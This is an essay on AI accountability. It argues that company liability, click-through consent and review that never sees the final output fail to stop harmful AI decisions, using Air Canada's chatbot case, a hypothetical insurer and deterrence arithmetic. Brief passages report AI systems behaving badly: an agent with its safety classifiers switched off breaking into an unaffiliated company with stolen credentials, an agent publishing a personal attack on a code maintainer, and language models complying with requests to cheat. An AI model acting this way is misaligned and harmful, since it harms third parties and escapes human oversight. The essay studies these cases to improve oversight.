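# Why company liability, click-through consent and misdirected review fail to control AI decisions

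## What makes responsibility a control on a decision

AI systems now make decisions that office staff used to make, such as whether an insurer pays a claim or what an airline promises a customer. The company usually says it is responsible for what its software does, its customers have accepted terms of use, and an employee reviews part of the work. Often, all of these arrangements were in place when a system made a harmful decision, and none of them affected it.

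Responsibility can settle who pays after harm has happened, and it can change what happens in the first place. It can do the first without the second, as a small Canadian dispute shows. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, which Air Canada did not allow. Relying on that answer, Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36, and the airline refused the refund. Fifteen months after the chatbot's answer, the Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay C$812.02 in damages, interest and fees. Air Canada had been responsible for its chatbot the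 whole time, which the tribunal thought should have been obvious to it, but that responsibility did not prevent the wrong answer.

There is still a good case for responsibility of this general kind. Moffatt recovered money without having to show which employee had set up the chatbot. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, makes the wider point: Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), notes that a court can turn directly to an organisation and hold it to account for the collective outcome, without first working out which official did what. The law can go further and drop the question of carelessness as well. Under strict liability, as the legal economist Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, explains, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, so a court needs to observe only the harm. Under a negligence rule it must also work out how much care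 would have been right and how much the injurer took. Where a system makes a great many small decisions, this economy may matter more than anything else, because a person placed in front of each decision could cost more than the errors do. A popular version of the argument appears in IBTimes Australia's *AI Safety for Business*, an opinion piece by the lawyer and AI entrepreneur Sean Callagy, who thinks the public would have far less to fear if every company simply accepted responsibility for what its AI does. (He also wants businesses to name a person who reviews the serious decisions, which rather suggests that acceptance alone is not enough.)

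Liability does not even compensate victims reliably. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, the jurist Oliver Wendell Holmes thought accident lawsuits were a very poor way to compensate people, since they take so much time and money and help only those whose injurer was at fault and can pay. Shavell cites estimates that the American system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that reaches a victim. The prospect of paying may make a company more careful, but how much more depends on a calculation about lawsuits and costs. A company can also be fully liable even if no one examined the decision that did the harm.

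### The terms

A *decision* is one output or action of an AI system that takes effect on someone, such as a refused claim, a payment or a deleted file. The chatbot's reply counts because Moffatt relied on it to buy tickets, but an unsent draft does not. *Control* is anything that changes which decisions take effect, rather than who pays afterwards. *Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm or accept punishment for it.

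In Bovens's standard account, *accountability* is a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a superior, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and defend what he or she did, the forum can ask questions and reach a verdict, and the actor may face consequences as a result. Publishing information is therefore not enough, because no particular forum has to scrutinise it. Explaining oneself is not enough either if no consequence can follow, since Bovens sides with those who treat the possibility of sanctions as part of the definition. The forum need not actually impose any.

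An AI system fits the actor's role badly. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, argues that people too often cannot question today's AI or discuss things with it, let alone sanction it. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, think the law could solve part of this problem by treating some AI agents as maritime law treats ships. A court can arrest and sell a ship when its owner is out of reach, and it might likewise seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. That would give injured people something to claim against, but the seizure would come after the harm, as the order against Air Canada did. Someone still has to be able to act if a harmful decision is to be stopped before it takes effect.

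Bovens also calls accountability retrospective by nature, but he adds that many actors anticipate a forum's bad verdict and adjust what they do. This is how having to answer later can change a decision now. An official who expects to be asked about a particular letter has a reason to read it before it goes out. If she doesn't expect to be asked, cannot hold the letter back, or never sees it, an inquiry next year makes no difference to the letter.

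The terms *consent* and *review* are also vague. Consent is agreement by the person whom a decision affects. With software, it is mostly *click-through consent*, which means accepting standard terms with one click before any particular decision exists. Review means that a person examined something, which might be a policy document, a sample of last month's cases or a one-line summary. The reviewer needs to have examined the *final output*, which is the exact text, payment, command or ruling that takes effect.

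A reviewer who has the final output on the screen may still not check it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes cases in aviation and task monitoring where people acted on incorrect advice from automation and overlooked problems it had not flagged. There is also evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis.

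### An insurer

Suppose a health insurer's AI system decides 10,000 claims a month and refuses 2,000, 100 of them wrongly. Each wrong refusal does $3,000 of harm on average, or $300,000 a month in total.

The insurer can point to three arrangements. It states publicly that it is responsible for its AI. When they enrolled, its policyholders accepted terms that allow automated claims handling. A medical director signs the refusals, with one signature for a whole list of claims.

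The harm averages $150 across all 2,000 refusals, so it is worth spending at most roughly that much to check each one. A person can read a letter for less. If the system were instead giving parking discounts and the expected harm per decision were a few cents, it wouldn't make sense for a person to read each one, and the case for relying on general responsibility would be much stronger.

### Four conditions

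Responsibility controls a decision when four things are true of it:

1. It names the action.
2. It falls on someone able to stop that action.
3. That person sees the final output in time.
4. A consequence depends on what that person does.

The list is a working test for judging arrangements like the insurer's, and has no standing in law. The closest published equivalent is in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which holds that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they have causal power over the system or its effects, epistemic access (enough knowledge of the situation to know what to do), self-control, and fitting intentions. Both lists include power and knowledge. The paper starts from a person who already has the job of overseer, so it needs no condition about naming one. The working test also requires a consequence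 instead of good intentions.

Suppose the insurer did meet all of these conditions for one refusal. A claims officer has this claim, by number, on her list, and the refusal letter cannot go out until she releases it. She reads the letter itself next to the policy and the doctor's note, notices that it cites an exclusion the policy does not contain, and holds it. If she released a wrong refusal, her manager would ask her why, and the answer would count in her appraisal.

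Suppose that, instead of giving her that list, the insurer made her and five colleagues jointly responsible for "fair claims handling". Each of the six could assume that another was reading this letter. Afterwards the manager could ask them all about fairness in general, but would have nobody to ask about this claim. This is a small instance of what Bovens and others call the problem of many hands. The insurer can avoid it by assigning a class of decisions, without going claim by claim, as long as anyone can tell whether a given claim falls inside the class. They can tell with "all refusals of physiotherapy", but not with "fair claims handling".

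The officer might instead have the claim on her list but no power to stop it. She reads the letter and objects, but the system posts it at midnight anyway. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for such cases. Their examples are a stop button that malfunctions and a workplace where nobody considers the overseer's actions by default. The officer can see the wrong refusal go out and still be blamed for it later. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of scapegoating, in which blame lands on a convenient target, among the recurring barriers to accountability for AI.

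People are less likely to notice when a reviewer can't see the final output. The officer may have a working stop button but a screen that shows only a claim number and the words "not covered". The invented exclusion is in the letter, so she sees nothing to object to. Or she may get the letter the morning after the patient does. Air Canada's website had a similar fault. The chatbot's reply linked to a page that gave the correct rule, and an employee who reviewed that page carefully would have found nothing wrong with it, but Moffatt acted on the reply itself.

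The requirement of a consequence is the most open to dispute, because a conscientious officer will hold a wrong letter even if nobody asks her about it. This is presumably why Sterz and colleagues speak of intentions. But then her conscience is the control, and the insurer's arrangement adds nothing that would remain after she moved to another department. The consequence must also favor careful review. If her appraisal counts only letters cleared per hour, every letter she stops to read counts against her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* offers some loose empirical support, listing accountability, along with task and interface, among the factors with which automation bias appears to vary.

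The conditions therefore work only together. In *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on large language models, accountability likewise requires an actor, a forum, standards, a process and implications to all be present. Meeting all four conditions still does not guarantee a good decision, because the officer may be tired or may trust the system too much. Sterz and colleagues cover part of this problem under self-control, with the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The EU's AI Act explicitly addresses over-reliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, an overseer of a high-risk system must be able, among other things, to remain aware of automation bias and to decide not to use the system in a particular situation. An overseer can have both abilities without having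 this letter in front of her or any reason to stop it.

Each of the insurer's three arrangements fails for a different reason. The company says it is responsible for its AI but names none of the 2,000 refusals, so no employee is given a particular letter to stop. The terms accepted at enrolment place responsibility on policyholders, who agreed to automated claims handling but cannot stop a refusal. The medical director can withhold her signature, but she signs a list of claims and does not see the final letters sent to patients. All 100 wrong refusals therefore go out, and anything the company later pays towards the $300,000 of harm goes to people who have already gone without treatment or paid for it themselves.

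## Finding who answers for each decision

The insurer can check whether anyone could have held back the letter for each of its 100 wrong refusals. It lists the decisions its system makes, traces each one back through the human choices that led to it, and writes down the name of anyone who could have prevented it. Control depends on these names, which are often missing.

### Listing the decisions

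The list should begin with whatever leaves the company, such as letters, payments and requests for documents. An organisation chart is a worse starting point because it shows departments, and a harmful decision may belong to none of them. The insurer's list would have at least 10,000 entries a month, far too many to trace one by one, so the insurer has to trace them by class, such as "all refusals of physiotherapy".

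Some entries are easy to miss because nobody calls them decisions. If the system asks a patient for one more doctor's report and the patient gives up, the request has had the effect of a refusal. A recommendation that staff almost always follow also belongs on the list, because it effectively settles the outcome. The American insurer UnitedHealth is in such a dispute over a tool called nH Predict. According to Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, the tool denied care that physicians had approved, and a lawsuit alleges that the company knew of a 90% error rate and counted on fewer than 1% of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and maintains that the tool was only a clinical guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case is still open, so neither account should be assumed true. A list naming the reviewer for each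 refusal, with a count of how often reviewers departed from the tool, would give both sides something to check.

### Tracing a decision back

People who look for the cause of a harm tend to stop too early. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reviews experiments in which people generally held events close to an outcome more responsible than earlier ones. One experiment found that this tendency almost disappears if the earlier person broke a norm and the later one did not. At the insurer, suspicion would probably fall first on the medical director, because she signed last. She would then take the blame for a system she barely controls. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone".

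A fixed set of stages makes it harder to stop early. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, divides the making of an AI output into five layers of human choice, numbered from 0 to 4:

- **Layer 0** is the objective, the measure that training pushes the system to improve.
- **Layer 1** is training, including the choice of data and the later refinement of the system's behaviour.
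- **Layer 2** is deployment. A company, often a different one, puts the system to some use, writes its standing instructions, and adds or omits safeguards.
- **Layer 3** is the user's own instruction.
- **Layer 4** is the continuing duty to notice harm and correct it.

Separating permissions from the rest of Layer 2 is useful because the employee who lets a system send letters is often not the one who chose the system. In the case of the refusal letter that cites an exclusion the patient's policy does not contain, the insurer might have bought its system from a vendor. The trace might then look like this.

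| Choice (layer) | What someone chose | Who chose it | Could that person have stopped this letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective (0) | Match past claims decisions | Vendor's product lead | No, only made such letters rarer |
| Training (1) | Learn from letters written under many different policies | Vendor's data team | No, only made such letters rarer |
| Deployment (2) | Use the system for refusals as well as payments | Insurer's head of claims | Yes, months earlier, by leaving refusals to staff |
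| Permissions (2) | Post a whole list of letters on one signature | Insurer's head of IT | No, but could have given someone the chance |
| Instruction (3) | Refuse whatever is not clearly covered | Claims manager | Perhaps, with a narrower rule |
| Oversight (4) | Sign the list without the letters | Medical director | Yes, by holding up the entire list |

Most of these people affected how common such letters are, and did so long before this one existed. Only the medical director could have affected this letter on the day, and only by delaying every other refusal on the list.

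The early rows still matter, because some faults cannot be seen in a single decision. Hilbert cites an American algorithm that helped decide who received extra medical care and is representative of tools that affect roughly 200 million people a year. Its designers used patients' past healthcare costs as a stand-in for need, which skewed access against Black patients. A nurse who checked one patient's score against that patient's costs would have found nothing wrong. The person named beside those decisions has to be whoever chose costs as the measure.

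Hilbert goes further and argues that the chain of human intention behind an AI output never breaks. No current system writes its own objective from nothing, and if another model supplies the training signal, somebody set that model up too. He compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides, whose maker chose the sides and their weighting but not the side that came up. He grades each party's responsibility by how specific its intention was and by what it knew or should have known. For each party in the chain, a court can ask whether the choice belongs to that party, whether the choice caused a foreseeable harm, and what share of the blame follows.

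This is too easy to pass as a test of control, though it seems a sensible way to divide liability. If every output traces back to somebody at every layer, the insurer will find names behind its 1,900 correct refusals as readily as behind the 100 wrong ones, and it still won't know who could have changed the outcome. Even dividing liability may be hard in practice. Hilbert concedes that when separate companies supply the data, the base model, the fine-tuning and the deployment, it is difficult to prove how much each contributed.

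### When the instruction is only a goal

Tracing a decision to a person is especially hard when someone gave the system a goal and left the method open. One of Hilbert's cases concerns an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking many actions on its own. Its operator had switched off its safety classifiers and asked it to score well on a security test. The agent used stolen credentials to break into an unaffiliated company, in a campaign of roughly 17,600 recovered actions over four and a half days. Nobody had told it to do that, but the operator had chosen the goal and removed the safeguards, and the campaign lasted long enough for somebody to notice it.

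Experiments suggest that people ask for worse conduct when they can ask vaguely. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) had participants observe ten die rolls in private and paid them one cent for each point they reported, so anyone could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a program do it. Of those who used the program, some wrote an explicit rule for each of the six possible rolls, others picked one of three sets of example reports for it to learn from, and a third group only set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

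| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote explicit rules | about 75% |
| Chose training examples | about 50% |
| Set a goal on the dial | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were very close to those in the first study.

Köbis and colleagues counted any dial setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating, so the dishonest 85% includes people who chose a middle notch and may have thought of it as a compromise. The main findings held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories. They did not expect honesty to drop from 95% when people reported for themselves to 75% when cheating required them to spell out the lie.

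In another of their experiments, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for human agents and for language models, starting with GPT-4. Participants reported asking for cheating in about a quarter of their instructions, and there was no evidence that they asked it more of machines. About half of the human agents refused to cheat fully when told to, though they would have earned more by complying, while the models overwhelmingly complied. Prohibitions written for the specific task reduced the models' cheating but usually did not eliminate it. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Still, an insurer that replaces a claims clerk with a system may lose someone who would have objected, and it has one fewer person who can answer for the decision.

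The insurer's claims manager can likewise choose between writing a rule, such as "refuse physiotherapy after twelve sessions", and turning up a setting called "cost control". If she writes a rule and it is wrong, anyone can ask her why she wrote it. With the setting, she can truthfully say that she never asked for any of the wrong refusals. The experiments give a reason to prefer the written rule.

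The die-roll studies do not show that companies behave this way. The participants played alone for at most 60 cents, with no manager, auditor or reputation to worry about, and a company might be more or less careful than they were. The participants also wanted the false reports, but perhaps nobody wanted any of the insurer's 100 wrong refusals. If so, a clearer instruction would have no hidden intention to reveal.

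### Why the space for a name stays empty

In 1980 the political scientist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in government, where so many officials contribute to a result that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem to computing. She added other barriers to accountability, including the habit of treating bugs as nobody's fault and the way software owners claim its benefits while disclaiming responsibility for its harms.

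Nguyen and colleagues studied when accountability for an AI system is impossible, however hard people try, unless the arrangement around the system changes. They coded 15 papers selected from a database search and the papers' citations. They then went back to 27 interviews with AI professionals (13 technical, 7 legal and 7 who work on AI's social side) that they had recorded for a broader project. They produced nine categories divided into 20 themes, each with a diagnostic question.

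Three of the themes explain most of what goes wrong in a trace like the insurer's. Responsibility is *diluted* when roles, teams or companies share it until no one can be identified as answerable. It is *deflected* when a company uses disclaimers, terms of service or design choices to move it to someone else, such as the user. It is *nominal* when the person who holds it on paper has no authority to intervene. The support for these themes is uneven. Dilution within organisations appeared in 25 passages of the literature and 23 of the interviews, but nominal responsibility appeared in only three of each. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the counts measure how well grounded a theme is, not how common it is in practice. They also tried their questions on only one system, the open-source agent OpenClaw. They detected 17 of the 20 conditions there, but admit that its unusual autonomy may explain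 part of that score.

They also separate conditions that people can repair from those they cannot, which is more useful to someone with an empty list. For example, no arrangement will make an AI system feel a punishment. Dilution inside one organisation is among the more repairable conditions, and they suggest clear allocation of responsibility together with tracking.

A list can also come out empty when very few people were involved. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a *responsibility gap*. The makers and operators of such a machine can no longer predict or control what it does, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine cannot be blamed either. New York City's MyCity chatbot looks like an example. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* reports that the chatbot told business owners they could legally take a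 cut of their workers' tips, and that nobody at City Hall had programmed it to give that answer.

*Instrumental Robots* offers a good reply to Matthias. It treats such systems as instruments and argues that a person who uses an unpredictable machine to pursue a goal, at severe risk to an innocent person, is responsible if the harm occurs. On this view, unpredictability is a reason to take more care and does not excuse the person. California law now takes a similar approach. According to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, since January 2026 a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Both approaches identify someone to blame for MyCity's advice, but neither provides a person to catch it before a business owner reads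 it.

### When nobody knows whose agent it was

With AI agents, the insurer may not even know which system made the decision. An agent may divide its task among thousands of subagents, and Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told Harvard Magazine that by the end no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions.

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, illustrate the problem with an invented case set in 2030. A man accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult models from other companies, and some of those consult an outside mapping service. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and no one claims the agent that authorised the connection.

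Something like this has already happened on a smaller scale. In a case that Nguyen and colleagues examine, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. After its code was rejected, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. The agent had a human-sounding identity on several sites, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. The attack also came too soon after the rejection for any human overseer to step in.

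Arbel and colleagues use the term *thin identification* for tying each AI action to a human principal, and compare it to the rules that require banks to identify their customers. They propose a new kind of company, run by AI systems and owned by identifiable humans. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate, so every recognised action could be traced to an owner. This would have given the matplotlib maintainer someone to complain to, though perhaps only after the attack. The insurer is better placed because it runs its own system and can refuse to start any agent that has no named owner inside the company.

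### Gaps and diffusion among three approvers

AIhub writes that when an AI agent goes wrong, the failure is "everyone's and no one's". Logicians have recently separated these two complaints using a narrow notion called *counterfactual responsibility*. A person is responsible for an outcome if, at some point, he or she had a strategy that would have prevented it no matter what the others did. A procedure has a *responsibility gap* if a bad outcome can occur with nobody responsible for it, and it allows *diffusion* if two or more people can be responsible for the same outcome.

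Suppose the insurer appoints three approvers, Ruth, Omar and Lena, to vote simultaneously on each refusal letter, which goes out if at least two release it. All three release a wrong one. Ruth could not have guaranteed a different result, because Omar and Lena would have outvoted her. The same is true of Omar and Lena, so nobody is responsible and there is a gap. The definition is so strict that it also excuses the two who release a letter in a two-to-one vote, although either could have changed the result by switching and many people would want to blame them.

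If the rule instead let any one of the three hold a letter, and they all released the wrong one again, Ruth, Omar and Lena could each have stopped it alone. All three would be responsible, which is called diffusion. This rule is better in one way, because it gives three chances to catch the error. But each approver can leave the careful reading to the other two, as the six colleagues in charge of "fair claims handling" could, and can blame them afterwards. Jiang and Naumov (2025) mention both dangers in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, calling them the bystander effect and the circle of blame.

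Taking turns, though a natural fix, helps less than one might hope. In this version of the majority rule, Ruth votes first, then Omar, then Lena, and each knows the earlier votes. A wrong letter can now go out in these ways.

| Ruth | Omar | Lena | Who could have guaranteed a hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | Either vote | Nobody (gap) |
| Release | Hold | Release | Lena |
| Hold | Release | Release | Omar and Lena (diffusion) |

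In the bottom row, Ruth has already voted to hold, so Omar could have settled the matter by also voting to hold. When he didn't, Lena could have. The same small committee under the same rule can therefore produce a gap, a single responsible person or diffusion, depending on how its members vote. Under the rule that lets anyone hold a letter, taking turns would change nothing because, as Jiang and Naumov point out, a person who can prevent an outcome when everyone acts at once can still prevent it when they act in order.

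Their example of a gap that no ordering removes is death-row clemency in states where the clemency board and the governor must both agree to spare the prisoner. If the board says no, the governor cannot overrule it, and the board could not have saved the prisoner alone because the governor might have refused. An insurer creates the same gap if it lets an AI's refusal of a claim stand unless a claims officer and the medical director both agree to reverse it.

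A single decider avoids all of this. If Lena alone decides, only she could have done otherwise, so exactly one person is responsible every time. Jiang and Naumov treat this as the obvious solution. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) examines whether there are others for procedures in which people act one after another, knowing all the earlier moves. Naumov and Tao call someone a *dictator* at a given point if that person can bring about any of the possible decisions from there, whatever the others do. They prove that a procedure free of diffusion must be an *elected dictatorship*, which means that every path through it reaches a point where somebody is a dictator. If only two people take part, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

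At the core of the proof, suppose the last person to act can still choose between holding and releasing. If somebody earlier could also have forced a hold, both of them could have prevented a release, which is diffusion. To avoid this, nobody earlier may be able to force a hold, and every option must still be open when the last person acts, which makes that person a dictator. Most of the full proof goes into first shrinking each procedure to the smallest one that leaves everyone's powers unchanged. With two people, the procedure amounts to a contest over who becomes dictator first, and by a standard result in game theory, one of them can always win it.

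Jiang and Naumov report a similar result for gaps, from Naumov and Tao's earlier study of procedures with several rounds in which everyone acts at once. If everyone has full information, the procedures without gaps are exactly the elected dictatorships. The assumptions matter. Naumov and Tao note that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, because people vote without seeing each other's choices. But the insurer's first committee votes this way, and it has a gap.

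A "dictator" in Naumov and Tao's sense can be quite ordinary. Suppose Ruth only sorts the refusals, sending physiotherapy to Omar and everything else to Lena, and whoever receives a letter decides on it alone. Ruth cannot guarantee that any letter stops. Omar answers for physiotherapy and Lena for the rest, with no gap and no diffusion, although neither controls all the refusals. Letting the head of claims overrule them "to be safe" would be a mistake. If the head of claims could have reversed Omar's decision and did not, both would be responsible for the letter, and each could point to the other. Naumov and Tao's example is the American Congress, which is a dictator because it can kill any bill and can also pass one over a veto. When the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override, both could have made it law, so both are responsible for its failure.

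Despite these theorems, Jiang and Naumov say that many non-trivial procedures are free of both gaps and diffusion, but such procedures are hard to recognise. Even if each person acts only once and in a fixed order, checking a procedure from a compact description is Π₂-complete for diffusion and Π₃-complete for gaps, so nobody expects a fast general method. Three approvers with two options each can vote in eight ways, few enough to check by hand, but twenty can vote in more than a million. This is a good reason to keep approval procedures short.

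The definition requires power over a decision but not knowledge of it. Under it, the insurer's medical director is already responsible for all 2,000 refusals, although she has not read any of the letters.

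## Working out what company liability changes

The usual argument for relying on liability, even at an insurer where nobody reads the refusals, is that it deters harm. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to spend money avoiding it, and the law does not have to specify how. The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) gave this idea its standard form, in which the expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A company with a 2% chance of paying a $100,000 fine should therefore treat the fine as a $2,000 cost.

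The insurer's wrong refusals cause $300,000 of harm a month. Deterrence depends on how much of that the insurer pays, and on whether the payment affects anyone who can change the system.

### From the patient to the claims department

A wrong refusal costs the insurer nothing until a patient notices it, connects it with the insurer's system, makes a claim, proves the claim and collects the money. Some patients drop out at every step. Suppose the 100 wrong refusals dwindle like this:

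| What has to happen | Refusals left, of 100 | Why the others drop out |
|---|---|---|
| The patient notices the error | 50 | The letter cites an exclusion, and the patient assumes the policy contains it |
| The patient connects it with the system | 20 | The letter doesn't mention AI, so the patient blames the doctor's paperwork |
| The patient makes a claim | 5 | A claim takes months and may cost more than it recovers |
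| The patient proves the claim | 3 | The insurer holds the records |
| The insurer pays in full | 2 | One patient runs out of patience and settles for very little |

The insurer then pays $6,000 a month, or 2% of the harm. These figures are invented, but the lawsuit against UnitedHealth alleges that the company counted on even fewer patients challenging a refusal. Some harms never produce a claim. According to Harvard Magazine, New York City never had to answer in court for its MyCity chatbot's bad advice.

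Proof is difficult even for people who do sue. In *Panel*, Keith (2026) reports from a discussion among legal experts in Washington that a negligence claim generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury. The experts thought liability would be harder to establish if several parties had modified an open-source model, or if no person had intended what the agent did.

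Jake Moffatt completed every step of a claim against Air Canada, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision describes the effort this took. He kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, applied for the refund within a week, exchanged emails with the airline for months, did not accept a $200 coupon, and argued the case without a lawyer. The tribunal awarded him C$650.88 in damages. A passenger who had not taken a screenshot would probably have had no case.

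The money also has to affect the person who chose to use the system for refusals, in this case the head of claims. If the insurer's legal department pays the two successful patients out of its own budget, the head of claims may never hear about them, and would then see only that the system has cut the cost of handling claims.

### When review pays the insurer

The insurer could have someone read every refusal before it goes out. At 10 minutes a letter and $120 an hour, each reading costs $20, so 2,000 refusals cost R = $40,000 a month. If the readers catch a share c = 60% of the errors, they prevent 60 wrong refusals and cH = $180,000 of harm, where H = $300,000 is the monthly harm. Because cH is greater than R, the review is clearly worth doing for everyone taken together.

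The insurer's own calculation is different, because it saves only the part of the harm that it would have had to pay for. If q is that share, review saves the insurer qcH, and it is worth the money only if

q × c × H > R, or q > R / (cH).

With these numbers, the threshold is 40,000 / 180,000, or about 22%.

| Share of harm the insurer pays (q) | Review saves it | After the $40,000 cost |
|---|---|---|
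| 2% | $3,600 | –$36,400 |
| 10% | $18,000 | –$22,000 |
| 22.2% | about $40,000 | about 0 |
| 50% | $90,000 | +$50,000 |
| 100% | $180,000 | +$140,000 |

At 2%, an insurer that cares only about money will not pay for review, even though it is liable for every wrong refusal.

Better courts alone would not raise q to the threshold for this insurer, because only 20 of the 100 patients ever connect the refusal with the system. Even if all 20 sued, won and collected every dollar, q would be only 20%. To reach the threshold, more patients would have to find out that something went wrong.

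The formula leaves out lawyers' fees and lost customers, which also cost the insurer money. They should count towards q, and one notorious case could raise it a lot. The formula also leaves out the money the insurer keeps when it wrongly refuses a claim. In the extreme case, the whole $3,000 is a treatment bill that the insurer should have paid. Catching an error then costs the insurer that bill as well as the reader's time, so q would have to exceed 122% before review paid for itself, and compensation alone can't raise q above 100%.

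### Why a larger penalty may not be enough

If few victims collect, a court or legislature can make each payment larger. When only 2% of the harm leads to payment, each successful claim would have to cost the insurer about 11 times the harm to reach the 22% threshold, or roughly $33,000 instead of $3,000. For the insurer to face the full harm, each claim would have to cost it 50 times the harm, or $150,000. A large insurer could afford either amount.

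The law professor John Coffee's 1981 article *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* explains why this stops working. A company cannot pay more than it has. Coffee's example is a corporation worth $10 million that could gain $1 million by breaking the law. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, the fine needed to deter it is more than $10 million, which it cannot pay. He called this the *deterrence trap*. Fines close to the limit also harm people who had no part in the offence, such as employees who lose their jobs, and judges hesitate to impose them.

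Steven Shavell's paper *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) makes a related point about accidents. A *judgment-proof* party, one that could cause more harm than it can pay for, has too little reason to be careful or buy insurance, and too much reason to go into a dangerous business.

Suppose the vendor of the insurer's system is a small firm with $1 million in assets. Each year there is a 10% chance that a fault in its software does $10 million of harm across all its clients. Testing would cost $60,000 a year and halve that chance, reducing the expected harm by $500,000, so the vendor ought to do it. But under strict liability the vendor can lose only its $1 million. Testing would lower its expected payment by only $50,000, from $100,000 to $50,000, which is less than testing costs, so the vendor doesn't test.

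A negligence rule does better here. If a court would count testing as reasonable care, a vendor that tests owes nothing when the fault occurs anyway. Testing then saves the vendor the whole $100,000, so it will spend the $60,000 on testing. But the court must know that testing was the right precaution, and strict liability was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

The law can also require the vendor to insure against harm it could not pay for itself. Keith's panel discussed a scheme for AI modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which governs insurance and liability for American nuclear power. The experts doubted that anyone could price the risk well, because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share the same weaknesses. If an insurer cannot tell a careful vendor from a careless one, it will charge them the same premium, and vendors will again lose the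 incentive to test.

The main problem with the health insurer is that so few people ask it to pay, rather than any of these issues. It can easily pay $3.6 million a year.

### What companies had to answer for in three cases

Courts and governments have assigned responsibility for very different things. In Moffatt's case, it was one passenger's loss. The Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay within 14 days but did not require any change to the chatbot. The law allows the tribunal, in some cases, to order a party to do something or stop doing it, but Moffatt had claimed only money. A year before the ruling, the airline had admitted that the chatbot used "misleading words", and an employee wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. If the airline did correct the answer, it was probably more because of a customer's email than because of the ruling.

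A regional court in Munich, LG München I (2026), went further in a case about Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. Two publishers found that the summaries described them as running subscription scams. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, the court held Google directly liable and prohibited it from repeating a list of specific statements about the publishers. Each breach can cost Google up to €250,000.

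This order is much closer to control than the one against Air Canada because it applies to precisely specified future outputs. The case also shows how slowly an order arrives. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026) reports that the publishers' lawyer wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google replied the same day that it could not process the complaint at that address. The publishers sent it again through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar summary, and two weeks later Google asked for more information. Google had replaced the false summaries by the time of the judgment, but the court granted the order because nobody could reliably rule out their return.

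The first source cited in both summaries was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers. The court thought Google was able to check summaries against their sources, but did not order it to do so. A third publisher defamed by a summary would therefore need its own lawsuit, unless Google responds to the ruling by checking everyone's summaries.

It might. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, expects liability to push Google to invest until such errors are rare. He cites tests in which about 10% of overviews contained mistakes, and works out that this would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. (The figure assumes that every Google search produces an overview, so it is too high, but the true number is surely beyond what courts could handle one at a time.)

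The legal position is unsettled. *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable for AI-generated search overview* (The Decoder, 2026) reports that Google plans to appeal the Munich ruling, and that a Berlin court reached the opposite conclusion days later, though in a different context. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) reports that courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm have ruled similarly to the Munich court on different legal grounds, and that the Hamm case can now go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

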